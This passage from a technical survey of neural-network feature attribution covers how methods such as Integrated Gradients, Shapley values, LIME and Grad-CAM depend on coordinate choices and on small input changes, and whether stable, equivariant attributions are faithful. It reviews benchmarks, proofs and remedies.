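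and zero for all other directions. This gives at most two nonzero attributions, however many features there are. It also relies on Euclidean length, so it settles the choice among rotated bases but not the choice of units. For f = x₁ + x₂ the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 in the original coordinates but about 2.12 and −0.12 in z.

Some researchers deliberately use the dependence on the basis. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) defines Integrated Gradients for any invertible, differentiable transformation of the input, so a user can attribute a prediction to frequencies instead of moments in time. This also allows new baselines, such as the same signal with certain frequencies filtered out.

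### One effect in two bases

*Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* shows how much the choice of basis can matter in practice. The study trained a network to predict age from the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex, using brain scans from 934 people with normal cognition, then applied it to 2,278 scans of 464 people with mild cognitive impairment. The gap between predicted and actual age grew 0.375 years per year faster (95% interval 0.153 to 0.597) in people with deposits of the protein amyloid.

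The researchers divided this difference among the 68 regions and, separately, among the 68 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each of which is a pattern of thickness across all regions. To score an eigenvector, they multiplied the displacement along it by the average gradient along it, (v·Δ)(v·ḡ), and combined these products across scans using the statistical model's weights.

| Basis | Largest contribution | Share of the difference |
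| --- | --- | --- |
| Regions | left inferior parietal, 0.029 | 7.7% |
| Eigenvectors | first eigenvector, 0.312 | 83.2% |

The effect looks diffuse in the regional scores but appears to have one main source in the eigenvector scores. Both sets of scores add up to the same difference, and they are compatible because the first eigenvector is spread over the regions.

The study also tested the eigenvector scores by changing the network's input. Keeping only the first eigenvector left a difference of 0.296, close to its score of 0.312. Removing it left a difference of 0.062, close to the others' combined score of 0.063. In ten networks retrained from different starting points, the first eigenvector's share ranged from 78.8% to 83.5%.

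This is good evidence that the network relies on the pattern, but it doesn't show that the regional scores are wrong, because those scores describe regions. The eigenvectors also depend on how thickness is scaled. The researchers first divided each region's thickness by its standard deviation, and the covariance matrix would generally have had different eigenvectors if they had used raw millimetres.

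### Does a coordinate axiom single out Integrated Gradients?

The way Integrated Gradients behaves under mixing seems to contradict a claim by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Bushnaq and colleagues used the method to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They wrote that it uniquely satisfies a list of requirements that includes "consistency under coordinate transformations". A forum post, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, sets out the argument:

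1. Require implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, and zero attribution for features that the output does not depend on. By a theorem of the economist Eric Friedman, the method must then collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. No path may reverse direction in any coordinate.
2. Add a coordinate axiom. Rotate the axes so that the first one points straight from the baseline to the activation vector. The first coordinate must then receive the whole attribution and the others must receive zero.
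3. Consider a function that rises along the straight line from baseline to input and falls off to either side. A path that leaves the line must return to it further along, where the function is higher. It gains more on the return than it lost on leaving, and this gain counts as a positive attribution to directions perpendicular to the line.
4. Only the straight path satisfies the axiom, and that path gives Integrated Gradients.

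As a numerical example of step 3, let f = s·exp(−r²), where s is the distance along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and r is the distance from the diagonal. The prediction rises by 1.41 between these points. A path through the corner (1, 0) attributes about 0.20 of this rise to r, although r is zero at both ends.

The axiom applies only to perpendicular axes of unit length, and only if one of them lies along the difference between input and baseline. The coordinates z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ are not perpendicular, and neither axis lies along (1, 1), so the failure in these coordinates does not contradict the theorem.

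Even in the case it covers, the axiom conflicts with the vector law. For f = x₁ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45° puts the first axis along (1, 1). The vector law then requires the attribution to become (0.71, −0.71), but the axiom still requires (1, 0), even though the first entry now refers to the diagonal.

Uniqueness also depends on how one reads the axiom. Baseline Shapley also satisfies it if one recomputes the values in the rotated basis, because every coordinate except the first then equals its baseline value, so switching those coordinates on changes nothing. Step 3 excludes Shapley values only because it keeps the paths from the old basis and measures their contributions along the new axes.

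The special basis is also not very informative. It differs for every input, and one commenter on the post noted that for a single data point the relevant direction is always, trivially, the direction of the activation vector. Another commenter would give up completeness, which any nonzero method must also give up if it obeys the vector law.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give further uniqueness results, with four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey caution that such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These results are reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients to other methods of its class, but they do not make its scores independent of the basis.

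### Symmetries

Methods that multiply entry by entry do behave well under one kind of rotation or reflection, namely a reordering of the features. If P is a permutation matrix and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, then

(PΔ) ⊙ (Pḡ) = P(Δ ⊙ ḡ)

This generally fails for other rotations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies on this identity. Its method replaces the straight line with a path that adds the large structures of an image before the fine details. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that the attributions move with the image if the model has the corresponding symmetry, but only for operations that permute pixels, such as reflections and quarter turns.

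Crabbé and van der Schaar found the same restriction for a wider range of methods. Their guarantees require that the symmetry permute the features and leave the baseline unchanged. They tested this on models with exact symmetries, using cyclically shifted heartbeat recordings and clothing images, molecules with reordered atoms, three-dimensional objects with reordered points, and film reviews with reordered words. They used between 433 and 1,000 test examples for each data set. For the molecules and objects, which have too many orderings to try them all, they sampled 50 per example.

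Methods that met the conditions passed. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation failed because both use random baselines, which may not stay the same when the input moves. In one example, the model assigned exactly the same probability of "t-shirt" to an image and its shifted copy, but the two Gradient SHAP maps did not match.

In a second experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used image networks that were only approximately symmetric, and the scores of the attribution methods fell substantially. During training, one network's predictions remained almost invariant while the equivariance of its gradient broke down. This is unsurprising, because similar predictions do not guarantee similar gradients. Some of these tests also rotated images by 45°, which does not simply permute pixels and so falls outside the guarantee. A model's nearly symmetric predictions do not ensure that its attributions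 are well behaved.

### Changing the output coordinates

A model's outputs also have coordinates. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same function h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇h to the gradient of each score. A heatmap for one class score can therefore highlight pixels that have no effect on the probabilities. A heatmap for the difference between two scores avoids this problem because h cancels.

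Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, study networks that predict directions. To predict an angle, for example, a network may output a vector y = (y₁, y₂), which a fixed formula, the decoder, converts into the vector's angle. The vector's length has no effect on the prediction. Attribution methods explain a single number, and a common choice is the sum y₁ + y₂, which does depend on the length.

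Suppose one multiplies the outputs by a positive factor c(x) that equals 1 at the input in question. The angle stays the same everywhere, but the gradient of a target s(y) changes by

(y·∇s) ∇c

This is zero for every c only if ∇s is perpendicular to y. This holds for the angle but generally not for the sum.

Choosing a better target solves only part of the problem. On a circle, any smooth target has a maximum and a minimum, and at those points a small turn of y has no first-order effect on the target. For the sum y₁ + y₂, this happens when both outputs are equal. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that such points exist in higher dimensions too. They therefore use the derivative of the whole decoded prediction instead of the derivative of a single fixed target.

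For Integrated Gradients, the conversion has to happen along the whole path. They give the example

y = eᵇ(sin a, cos a)

where a sets the angle and b only the length. From (a, b) = (0, 0) to (π/2, 1), computing Integrated Gradients for y₁ and y₂ and converting the results to an angle at the end attributes about −2.56 to b. Integrating the gradient of the angle itself attributes zero.

In a synthetic test, one half of each image determined the direction and the other half determined only the length, and the network processed the halves in separate branches. Grad-CAM weighted by the gradients of the raw outputs placed 72% of its attribution on the half irrelevant to the direction when the direction was represented as a point on a sphere, and about 50% when it was represented as an angle. Grad-CAM applied through the decoder placed almost none there.

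This is close to a worst case because the branches are separate. When one network processed both halves, the Grad-CAM versions differed by less than one percentage point. In a series of 35 networks with partial sharing, the gap for plain gradients fell from 63 to 40 percentage points as sharing increased.

On real tasks, Bin Zaqy and Bent blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved.

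| Task | Sum of raw outputs | Decoder-invariant single target | Whole decoded prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction, 10% of pixels removed | 4.5° | not tested | 6.5° |
| Object orientation, six raw outputs, average over 10–90% removed | 48.9° | 49.2° | 63.0° |

In the second row, a single target that ignores what the decoder discards did no better than the raw sum, so nearly all of the gain came from following every direction in which the prediction could move. The gaze network already normalised its outputs, so its gain cannot have come from removing the effect of length.

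The results were less consistent for a third task, predicting the time of day from photographs of a plant. Applying Grad-CAM through the decoder improved the score for two networks and worsened it for the other two. LIME's ordinary regression treats 23:50 and 00:10 as 23 hours and 40 minutes apart, although they are only 20 minutes apart. Fitting LIME to the two raw outputs and converting to an angle afterwards avoids this jump at midnight, and this version scored higher for all four networks.

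### Methods and kinds of change

The table covers changes to the input coordinates, with any baseline, replacement value or feature limit converted too. "Same" means that no score changes, and "total only" means that the scores change but their sum does not. A star marks entries that also require converting the noise or neighbourhood.

| Method | Shift | Change of units | Monotone map of each feature | Rotation | Any linear mixture |
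| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | same | covector law | covector law | vector and covector laws | covector law |
| Gradient times input | changes | same | changes | total only | total only |
| SmoothGrad | same | covector law* | changes | vector and covector laws | covector law* |
| LIME, numerical samples | same | covector law* | changes | vector and covector laws | covector law* |
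| LIME, on/off switches | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| LRP, basic rule | total only | same | rule does not apply | total only | total only |
| LRP, squared weights | same | total only | rule does not apply | total only | total only |
| Grad-CAM | same | same | same | same | same |
| Integrated Gradients | same | same | total only | total only | total only |
| Baseline Shapley, exact SHAP | same | same | same | total only | total only |

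## How common methods behave under small input changes

Researchers first showed that attributions can be unstable by deliberately altering inputs. In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues found that minor changes to a photograph could substantially change the heatmap while the network's prediction stayed the same. A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated local Lipschitz ratios for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hides one feature at a time and records how much the prediction changes. None of these methods needs a gradient, so the question of stability was no longer only about saliency maps.

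Ghorbani and colleagues changed the heatmap without controlling what it turned into. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that one can also choose the resulting heatmap. They searched automatically for barely visible changes to a photograph that moved the heatmap towards a target while keeping the network's output almost constant. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a photograph of a cat. In another, the heatmap showed a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it.

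The experiment tested six methods under small input changes: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, LRP and PatternAttribution. Each test used the network VGG-16 and 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were comparable for three other networks and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

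These are worst cases, not the drift to expect from ordinary camera noise.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output as x, which is like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays constant. Let n = ∇f/‖∇f‖ be the direction of the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of f.

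1. A small step u along the surface changes the gradient by Hu.
2. The part of Hu parallel to n changes only the gradient's length. The rest turns it, so n changes by (I − nnᵀ)Hu/‖∇f‖.
3. The largest size of this change for a step of length 1 is the surface's largest principal curvature, λ.
4. Adding up the steps along the shortest route within the surface, of length d(x, y), gives

‖n(x) − n(y)‖ ≤ λ · d(x, y)

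where λ is now the largest curvature anywhere nearby. Step 2 divides by ‖∇f‖, so the bound needs the gradient to stay away from zero.

ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace max(0, u) with a rounded version, softplus:

s(u) = ln(1 + exp(βu)) / β

The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so its graph bends gently when β is small. They prove that with softplus, λ is at most βC, where C depends on the network's weights.

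The earlier example, the function that returns the larger of x₁ and x₂, shows the effect. One can write it as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and replace the ReLU with a softplus with parameter β. The smoothed function has the same output at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) for every β.

| β | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Change in direction | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | over 10 |
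| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this example the bound is almost exact for small β. It is less informative for real networks, partly because d(x, y) is measured along the surface, and two photographs with nearly identical pixels can still be far apart along it if the surface is crumpled.

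The bound also does not cover changes in the gradient's length. For a one-layer model H(w·x), the surfaces are flat and the gradient always points along w or directly against it, so there is no drift within a surface. The gradient's length can still vary as the output changes.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a line, which one might expect to remove such jumps. For a one-layer model, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* bounds its Lipschitz constant by

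max|H′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖

where x′ is the baseline, so curvature still matters. With kinks, averaging may not help at all. In the example above with ordinary ReLU and baseline (0, 0), the whole line to (1, 0.99) lies where x₁ is larger, and the whole line to (0.99, 1) lies where x₂ is larger. Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other, exactly as the gradient does.

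### Methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME and occlusion compare predictions with and without certain features. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that the stability of such methods depends on the model's own Lipschitz constant and not on its curvature. Their theorem has the form

‖φ(x, f) − φ(y, f)‖ ≤ (removal factor) · (summary factor) · ‖x − y‖

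The removal factor depends on what replaces a removed feature, and the summary factor depends on how the method combines the resulting predictions. Here L is the model's Lipschitz constant, B is the largest absolute value of its output, and n is the number of features.

| Choice | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Replace with baseline values, or with values drawn from the whole data set | L |
| Replace with values drawn from data that agree with the remaining features | L + 2BM |
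| Combine as Shapley values, Banzhaf values or occlusion | 2√n |
| Combine as the average prediction when the feature is present (the method RISE) | √n |

The proof for baseline values and Shapley values is short:

1. Take two inputs at distance d and remove the same features from both. The same baseline values fill the gaps, so the two hybrid inputs are at most d apart, and their predictions differ by at most Ld.
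2. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two predictions. Each prediction moves by at most Ld, so the average moves by at most 2Ld.
3. There are n such values. If each moves by at most 2Ld, the whole vector moves by at most 2√n · Ld.

This argument doesn't use derivatives, so it also holds for functions with kinks. The table compares four methods on the function max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0).

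| Method | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) | Ratio to input change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

The theorem allows a ratio of up to 2.8 here. If the inputs moved closer together, the first two ratios would grow without limit and the last two would stay at 1. But the top feature changes in every row, so a score based only on ranks would not distinguish the four methods.

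Replacing features with values that fit the remaining ones, as SHAP does in its exact form, is less stable because changing the input also changes the replacement values. The constant M limits how fast the distribution of these values can shift. For two standardised Gaussian features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M = 0 if the features are uncorrelated, about 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and about 5 if it is 0.99. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, a correlation of 0.99 raises the removal factor from L to roughly L + 10. However, this kind of removal gives equal attributions to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, which makes it harder to hide what a model does by changing its outputs on unrealistic ones.

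The summary factor, 2√n, is often far larger than necessary. For a colour photograph with 150,528 features, it is about 776. But for a linear model with baseline removal, the attribution for feature i changes by wᵢ times the change in that feature, so the attribution's Lipschitz constant is at most L regardless of the number of features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are conservative, as they found in their experiments.

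An intermediate result from Lin and colleagues leads to a much better bound for Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every set of other features. Each feature belongs to half of the 2ⁿ possible sets, so the squared changes in all the predictions add up to at most 2ⁿ⁻¹L²‖x − y‖². The result shows that the Banzhaf formula multiplies the Euclidean norm of these changes by at most 2/√(2ⁿ), so the Banzhaf values change by at most √2 · L‖x − y‖, regardless of n. However, Banzhaf values are not complete. Shapley values have the smallest multiplier of this kind among a broad class of complete methods.

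LIME has no single factor, because its result depends on the weighting of samples, the penalty and other settings. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion are special cases of LIME, and its default settings come close to such cases. The theorem also assumes exact calculation with a fixed list of features, but in practice LIME draws random samples, and for images it first divides the picture into patches. A slightly changed picture may get different patches, which the theorem doesn't cover.

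### A benchmark that keeps the prediction fixed

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published the largest of the recent comparisons in April 2026. It covers about 70,000 images and four networks, three of them convolutional and one a vision transformer. It tests Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a sampling-based relative of Integrated Gradients. They changed each image in five ordinary ways: rotation, a sideways shift, brightening, random noise and JPEG compression. Their filter discards pairs of original and changed images with different predicted classes.

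Their score is the average of three numbers:

- structural similarity, which compares the local brightness and texture of two heatmaps
- Spearman's rank correlation ρ, rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2
- the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map, as a share of all values that are in either top 100

A perfect match scores 1. Two maps with no similarity and no overlap still score about 0.17, because the rescaled correlation is 0.5 for a random order.

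The filter left much less data than the size of the benchmark suggests. On ImageNet, it kept between 36% and 68% of pairs for rotation, depending on the network, and between 70% and 73% for noise. It kept fewer than 0.1% for each of the other three changes. The published ImageNet average of 63% matches the average for rotation and noise alone. Across all five changes, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's detailed figures average about 25%.

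They attribute the low rates to black borders, saturated pixels and compression artefacts. This is hard to accept, because it would be very surprising if brightening a photograph or shifting it by 20 pixels changed the label more than 99.9% of the time in standard networks. The set-up may be faulty. They also did not fine-tune the networks for CIFAR-10 or COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The results for rotation and noise on ImageNet are therefore the most useful, and the table averages them over the four networks.

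| Method | Rotation | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of data set and network. The main paper and its supplement report different averages (0.72 and about 0.81 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet), but Grad-CAM leads in both. Scores also depended on the network. Under noise, Integrated Gradients scored 0.61 on one convolutional network and 0.77 on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM's lead shrank to 0.05.

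The rotation scores are also flawed because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the heatmaps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. If a dog's head moves, the highlighted area should move with it, but this comparison counts the movement as instability. Their conclusion that geometric changes are more destabilising than noise may therefore be weak evidence about the methods.

### Stability and the resolution of Grad-CAM

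Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM scores well because its maps are coarse. In the convolutional networks, each map is a 7 × 7 grid of numbers stretched to 224 × 224 pixels. Each number covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so small local changes tend to average out. If a method's errors were independent in every pixel, averaging over the 1,024 pixels in a block would make them 32 times smaller.

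Grad-CAM's coarseness also helps with the unaligned rotations. Turning a picture by 15 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels. This is less than the width of one Grad-CAM block, so a bright block still partly overlaps its old position, while a bright spot one pixel wide would not.

The separate parts of the score fit this account. Grad-CAM's broad pattern hardly moves, but the exact position of its peak shifts. On ImageNet, its rescaled rank correlation averaged 0.97, while Integrated Gradients averaged 0.60, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.2. Grad-CAM's overlap in the top 100 values was 0.31, or roughly 48 shared values out of 100, compared with 0.06, or about 11, for Integrated Gradients.

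Grad-CAM's stability therefore seems to come at least partly from giving up detail. That may be a good trade for checking whether a classifier relied on the dog or the book, but it is a poor one for finding a small lesion. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite a study of chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM located abnormalities significantly worse than radiologists did, with the largest gap for small and complex ones.

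A fair comparison would reduce every method to the same resolution, for example by averaging Integrated Gradients attributions over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. The benchmark doesn't do this, so it can't separate the effect of coarseness from any other advantage of Grad-CAM.

### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

The method that Myana and colleagues propose keeps full resolution and changes how the prediction is shared out. It walks from the baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. At each step k the prediction changes by some amount δₖ, and the method divides δₖ among the features:

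aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ δₖ, with wᵢₖ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here g is the gradient at step k. The weights at each step add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the change in the prediction. A small τ assigns nearly all of that change to the features with the steepest gradients, while a large τ spreads it evenly across features. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3, where pixel rankings and object outlines were still good and stability had stopped improving much.

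They tested eleven networks, six on ImageNet and five on photographs of pets. For the ImageNet stability tests, they made 50 small random changes to each of 100 photographs and recorded the worst result. They kept cases where the predicted class changed, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar discarded. They report that their method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next best.

The size of that lead depends heavily on which measure is used. The table gives two measures for the network ResNet101: max-sensitivity, which is an absolute change, and relative input stability, which divides the percentage change in the attribution by the percentage change in the input. Lower values are better for both.

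| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy-regularized | 0.000086 | 1.1 |
| IDGI (weights proportional to gᵢ²) | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102 |
| Blur IG (the path gradually removes blur) | 0.18 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG (the path avoids steep gradients) | 0.37 | 88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 30 |

SmoothGrad ranked third by one measure and last by the other. The entropy-regularized method's lead over the runner-up fell from a factor of 116 to a factor of 12. Its lead in relative input stability ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 13 across the six ImageNet networks, but it came last on one of the pet networks, a vision transformer.

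Absolute measures favour any method that returns small numbers. As τ grows, every weight approaches 1/n, so the features receive nearly equal shares. If the prediction changes by 1 between the baseline and a photograph with 150,528 features, an even attribution has a length of 0.0026. A 5% change in the prediction would then move the attribution by 0.00013, which is within the range of the method's results on ImageNet (0.00004 to 0.0003). A very low max-sensitivity could therefore come from spreading the prediction almost evenly across features, without making the attribution more informative.

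The method keeps useful information about which pixels matter. It did about as well as the best alternative when Myana and colleagues removed or restored pixels in order of attribution. But their three stability measures are all distances, so they don't show whether a small change to the input alters this order. The rank correlation and top-100 overlap in the other benchmark would test that.

Random changes also understate the worst case. When Myana and colleagues searched for harmful changes that did not alter the predicted class, the max-sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on ResNet101 tripled to 2.04. The max-sensitivity of their method rose only to 0.00013, and it was still the lowest on all six ImageNet networks. This test included only three methods because some of the others involve discrete choices that such a search can't handle.

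Changing one detail of the method can make it much less stable. Restoring the sign of each gradient in the weights made it about 50 times less stable on ResNet101, because a sign flips abruptly at zero. Replacing the black baseline alone with a random colour made it over 100 times less stable on ResNet101 but had almost no effect on another network.

Sengupta and colleagues use a third score, 1/(1 + mean drift), and report 0.99 out of 1 for Integrated Gradients under noise on CIFAR-10. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a score between 0.38 and 0.47 for the same method, also with noise on CIFAR-10. The two studies use different noise and networks, and their scores also measure different things. Dividing every attribution by 100 would push the first score closer to 1 and leave the second unchanged.

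### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy is to smooth only the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the heatmap with softplus instead of ReLU, using a β of around 1, and keep the original network for predictions. Lowering β restored the original heatmaps of manipulated photographs for all six methods. Raising the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. Explanations smoothed in either way remained considerably harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

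SmoothGrad and replacing ReLU with softplus are closely related. For a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. In deeper networks, the resemblance has been observed but not proved. Softplus takes much less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

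After smoothing, the heatmap describes a slightly different model. For the function that returns the larger of x₁ and x₂, the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0), because x₂ has no effect there. Smoothing with β = 1 changes the gradient to (0.73, 0.27), which assigns x₂ an influence it doesn't have in the original function.

The differences between ReLU and softplus can also build up from layer to layer. ReLU keeps an input of 0 at 0, but softplus with β = 1 turns it into ln 2, then ln 3, then ln 4, and reaches 2.8 after 16 layers. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) corrects this growth with a centred version of softplus. The network also learns β during training, with a penalty on large values. The deployed model itself then has low curvature, so no separate smoothed copy is needed.

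### Training a smoother model

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also changes the model. It starts with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction under the most harmful small changes to each image. It then adds a block near the start of the network to blur the feature maps. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images and the gradient's relative output stability, which measures how much the gradient changes relative to the change in the class scores. Lower stability values are better.

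| Images and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothing, output stability | 11.0 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

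Adversarial training made heatmaps more similar under noise, and blurring made them more similar still. Relative to changes in the class scores, however, adversarial training made heatmaps less stable, and blurring only partly offset this. Part of the reason may be that an adversarially trained network's scores change less, so dividing by the score change gives a larger ratio even if the heatmap changes no more than before.

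The loss of accuracy is about 10 percentage points on two data sets and 30 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. People may not notice this loss from the heatmaps. In one study, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classification without knowing which model had produced which map. Trust averaged 2.0 out of 5 for ordinary training, 3.1 for adversarial training and 3.1 with blurring. The images came from the clothing and CIFAR-10 sets, so the participants trusted the less accurate models more.

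Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is a milder option. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, and found that Shapley values moved less under the same input changes as they increased weight decay. Smaller weights lower the upper limits on a network's slope and curvature, so gradient methods benefit too.

Smoothing the explanation is the only one of these remedies that can be applied to a model already in use without retraining it. It suits people who want to know how the model behaves over a neighbourhood of the input. Training a smoother model makes more sense if the developers also want stable predictions and can accept the loss of accuracy, because the gradient then describes the model that people use.

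### What the tests would show for inverses

None of these benchmarks includes an inverse-based attribution. The closest method is PatternAttribution, which uses learned patterns along with the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated its attributions, as they did those of the other five methods.

For a model with one output, the simplest inverse is the pseudo-inverse g/‖g‖², which is the gradient g multiplied by a positive number. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each map before comparing brightness and texture, and their other two measures use only ranks, so the pseudo-inverse would get exactly the same score as the gradient. Its relative input stability would also be close to the gradient's for small input changes. Only absolute measures such as max-sensitivity would show how much the pseudo-inverse grows where the gradient is near zero.

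The stability of the covariance-weighted inverse is harder to predict. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix blends each pixel's value with those around it. This could make the heatmap more stable but less detailed, for much the same reason as Grad-CAM's. Testing this would require comparing the method with others at the same resolution.

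## Whether a stable and equivariant attribution is a faithful one

An attribution is faithful if it gives true information about how the model computes the prediction. Stability and coordinate equivariance only require attributions to be consistent with one another, so a method can meet both requirements perfectly without giving any such information.

### Input minus baseline

Consider the rule

φ(x, f) = x − x′

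which returns the difference between the input and the baseline for every model f. The attributions for two inputs x and y differ by exactly x − y, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The rule also obeys the vector law for every invertible A, as any difference between two inputs does. For a delivery of 10 kilometres in one hour, compared with no trip, the attribution is (10, 1) whether the company charges by the kilometre, by the hour or a flat fee.

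Stability alone also allows the constant explanation, but the vector law excludes it unless the constant is zero. Input minus baseline survives both requirements together. So does a variant that multiplies it by the change in the prediction:

φ(x, f) = (f(x) − f(x′)) · (x − x′)

The extra factor is the same number in every coordinate system, so the vector law still holds. On a bounded region, the rule is also stable if f has a finite Lipschitz constant. But the rule depends on the model only through this number, so if the prediction changes at all, the relative sizes of the entries are the same for every model. Requiring that an attribution depend on the model in some way is therefore not enough.

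A formal measure of faithfulness can miss the problem too. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses a measure called consistency, which is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Input minus baseline gets a perfect score because no two inputs have the same difference from the baseline. The gradient of a linear model scores worse because it is the same for every input, whatever the model predicts. The paper also shows that nobody can verify faithfulness from examples unless many inputs share one explanation, and with input minus baseline no two inputs do.

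### Whether inverses return the input

This worry applies especially to inverse-based methods. As in the delivery example, inverting the whole output change of an invertible model returns exactly x − x′, whether the model is trained or random.

The danger shrinks as one inverts less of the output. In a linear model, an input change Δx produces the output change JΔx, and the covariance-weighted inverse turns this into

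SJᵀ(JSJᵀ)⁻¹J Δx

The matrix in front of Δx is a projection. With k independent outputs, it keeps k dimensions of Δx and discards the rest, so with as many independent outputs as features, it returns Δx unchanged. With one output, it returns a multiple of the same vector, Sg, so the input can affect only the attribution's length and sign. A classifier with 1,000 classes keeps at most 1,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of a colour photograph, but that could be enough for a recognisable picture. In a nonlinear network, J also depends on the input and can carry information about the image.

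Shu's layer-by-layer inverse shows how strong this effect can be. The recovered inputs had an average cosine similarity to the original photographs of 0.93 for the convolutional network ResNet50 and 0.70 for a vision transformer. Shu does not treat similarity as a measure of success. When Shu combined the activations from one image, A, with the Jacobians from another, B, the result on the smaller ResNet18 had a similarity of 0.94 to B and 0.03 to A. The picture was supposed to show the content of the activations, but they hardly affected it. Shu takes this as evidence that the local computation determines the inverse, but one would also expect it from a method that recovers the image from the pattern of which units are on and off.

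The method doesn't simply copy the input, as the controls with empty targets suggested. Different channels gave different pictures of the same photograph, with an average similarity of 0.50 on ResNet18 and 0.10 on Swin-T, a vision transformer, whereas input minus baseline would be the same for every channel.

A picture of what a hidden state contains may still be unrelated to the prediction. The first vision transformer keeps one state for each of 49 image patches, plus a summary state that alone feeds the classifier. At the last layer tested, setting any patch's state to zero did not change the output, yet the method still produced a picture for every patch's state.

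Shu also replaced the activations of groups of channels with average values. Replacing the chosen channels lowered the model's preference for its predicted class more than replacing matched random channels did, in all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size. However, Shu chose these channels by gradient times activation, so the experiment is better evidence for that ranking than for the recovered pictures.

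One can test whether an attribution depends on the model or only copies the input by keeping the input fixed and changing either the model or the output being explained. The attribution should change if it depends on the model.

### Early evidence from 2018

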